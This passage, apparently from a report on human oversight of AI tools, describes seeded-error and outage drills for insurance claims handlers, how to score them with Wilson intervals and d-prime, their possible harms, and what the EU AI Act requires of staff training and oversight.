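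The company should take most of its seeded errors from mistakes the tool has made. Before the exercise, two experts agree on the right answer for every claim. A few other handlers decide the same claims without the tool, and the company removes any error that none of them could have avoided.

The drift is harder to notice because each estimate looks reasonable. The estimates are 14% too low after five weeks (1 − 0.97⁵) and 22% too low after eight. A handler who looks at one claim may attribute the difference to an expensive builder. The pattern appears only when someone compares several claims with the builders' invoices, which don't depend on the tool. Each simulated week lasts ten minutes, and the instructor tells the team this, in line with the nuclear examiners' rule about speeding up slow processes.

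An obvious alarm alerts the team to the outage, so their task is to find the four urgent claims, including one from a family with no heating in winter, and leave the rest for later. Two payments were in progress when the tool stopped, and only one went through. Handlers can check the bank's record to see which payment is missing, because repeating both would pay one customer twice and repeating neither would leave the other without money.

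Each part ends when the team completes the critical task or runs out of time. If time runs out, the instructor can return to a saved point, give a hint and let the team try again, but only the first attempt counts. The instructor stops the whole exercise if the staff are needed for a real emergency, if someone becomes distressed, or if anything from the training copy appears in the live system.

In the debrief, the handlers speak before the instructor reveals the errors. Suppose two of them approved the payment for the leak and so would get the same score. One never opened the plumber's report. The other read it but assumed the tool would apply the policy more accurately. The first may need more time for each claim, while the second needs to know the policy and feel free to overrule the tool.

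The instructor then goes through every seeded error and every correct recommendation that someone rejected. Otherwise, handlers might go back to work believing that the tool is usually wrong about water damage, which would be negative training.

### Scoring the exercise

Suppose that in the first part, the ten handlers catch 21 of the 30 errors (70%) and reject 9 of the 90 correct recommendations (a false-alarm rate of 10%).

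The catch rate is uncertain because 30 errors is a small sample. Its 95% confidence interval, calculated with the Wilson method, runs from about 52% to 83%. The interval for the false-alarm rate runs from about 5% to 18%. Both intervals assume that the results are independent. If all ten handlers had received the same three errors, the results would be a much weaker guide to how they would handle other errors.

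To combine the two rates, psychologists use a measure of sensitivity called *d′* ("d-prime"). It shows how well people distinguish wrong outputs from right ones, apart from how ready they are to reject things in general. The function *z* converts each rate into a position on the normal curve:

*d′* = *z*(0.70) − *z*(0.10) ≈ 0.52 + 1.28 ≈ 1.8

A *d′* of 0 would mean that the handlers rejected right and wrong recommendations at the same rate. Another team might catch 27 of the 30 errors but reject 27 of the 90 correct recommendations, which also gives a *d′* of 1.8. This team catches more errors because it rejects more recommendations of both kinds, not because it is better at telling right from wrong.

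The company's choice between the two teams should depend on how often the tool is wrong. Suppose 10 of 1,000 real recommendations are wrong. At the rates above, the first team would catch 7 of them and reject 99 correct ones, while the second would catch 9 and reject 297. The second team's caution may be worthwhile if a rejection only means that a colleague looks at the claim for two minutes, but it probably isn't if a customer has to wait another month.

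Handlers may also catch a smaller share of errors in real work than the exercise suggests. A quarter of the exercise's recommendations were wrong, far more than handlers would normally see, and people miss rare errors more often. The company could check this by inserting occasional errors into ordinary work, blocking the affected payments and restoring the original recommendations afterwards. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way.

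#### Why one test per person says little

Each handler saw only three errors. For someone who caught two of them, the Wilson interval runs from 21% to 94%, wide enough to include both careless and excellent handlers. A handler who catches 70% of errors in the long run would catch at most one of three about 22% of the time.

If the airport figures applied to this office, a test with three errors would have a reliability of only about 0.07. With an exercise every three months, it would take more than eight years to reach 100 errors per person. The office's real figure could be quite different, because claims handlers may vary more or less than screeners and the errors would differ. Still, the company shouldn't rank its staff on one afternoon's results. It can use them to find errors that many people miss, and to decide whether the team needs more time, better access to documents or more training.

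### Harms, and what might reduce them

Being watched can be enough to make staff start to distrust good advice. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers sorted items into categories with AI recommendations. Some knew that a human resources specialist would see how much they relied on the AI. They relied on it 14% less than the others, whose rate was 30.5%, and their work was less accurate. This happened even though the specialist could also see how well they did.

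The experiment had no seeded errors, so it doesn't show what effect a drill would have. But it suggests people may reject help to look competent, even when this makes their results worse. An employer can reduce this incentive by counting wrongly rejected advice as well as missed errors, and by keeping individual results from the people who decide on pay and promotion.

Drills may also make staff anxious. Hunter and colleagues worry that employees who could be tricked at any moment would find work unpleasant, and that some would switch to AI tools their employer can't monitor. They recommend checking on morale and explaining the purpose after each drill. Telling staff beforehand that drills happen, without giving the dates, would also help. Companies that send employees fake scam emails face a similar choice. A training copy avoids most of the problem because people know when the exercise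 starts and ends, but it shows less about how they behave on an ordinary day.

The third risk is that people learn to catch only the kinds of error the exercise uses. If every seeded error involves a missing report, handlers will open the reports and stop checking the sums. The airport in Buser's study replaced at least 10% of its images each year. An AI exercise probably needs to change its errors faster, because the tools change faster and colleagues can tell each other about the errors.

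A better safeguard is to compare the exercise with real work, as Buser and colleagues did with the covert tests. Experts could check a random sample of finished claims for errors that handlers let through. If teams that do well in the exercise let through at least as many real errors as other teams, the company should change the exercise or drop it.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some training, but this requirement has recently become less demanding. Article 4 originally required companies that provide or use AI systems to ensure their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy", which broadly means knowing how to use AI sensibly and what its risks are. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced this with a duty to take measures that support AI literacy, and states that companies need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".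 According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the change took effect on 27 July 2026.

The change was partly due to the cost of compliance, particularly for small companies. A strict duty would have been hard to apply to both a hospital and a shop that uses AI to write advertisements. But a company can now satisfy Article 4 without testing whether its staff can catch a wrong answer.

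The Act sets stricter duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's online text, requires providers to design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, notice anomalies, override the output and stop the system safely. Providers must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and that a duty to make people aware of it is hard to enforce.

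*Article 26*, in the European Commission's online text, requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If these organisations have reason to think that using a system as instructed may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. An organisation with no fallback would find it hard to suspend a system quickly, so an outage exercise would be sensible preparation. Neither article mentions such exercises.

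These duties don't apply yet. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules. Systems on the market before those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make systems intended for public authorities comply.

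No regulator seems to require staff to practise with seeded errors in general AI tools, or to practise working without the tools. Airport screening is the closest precedent. Britain regulates the use of threat image projection for cabin baggage, according to *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*, a page by QinetiQ, which has supported the British system for more than 20 years. Screeners all look for similar objects in similar images, so a common test is much easier to write for them than for every job that uses AI.

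Technical standards could still make the EU's duties more specific. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems had been published by then, on how AI providers manage quality. The others were still in development.
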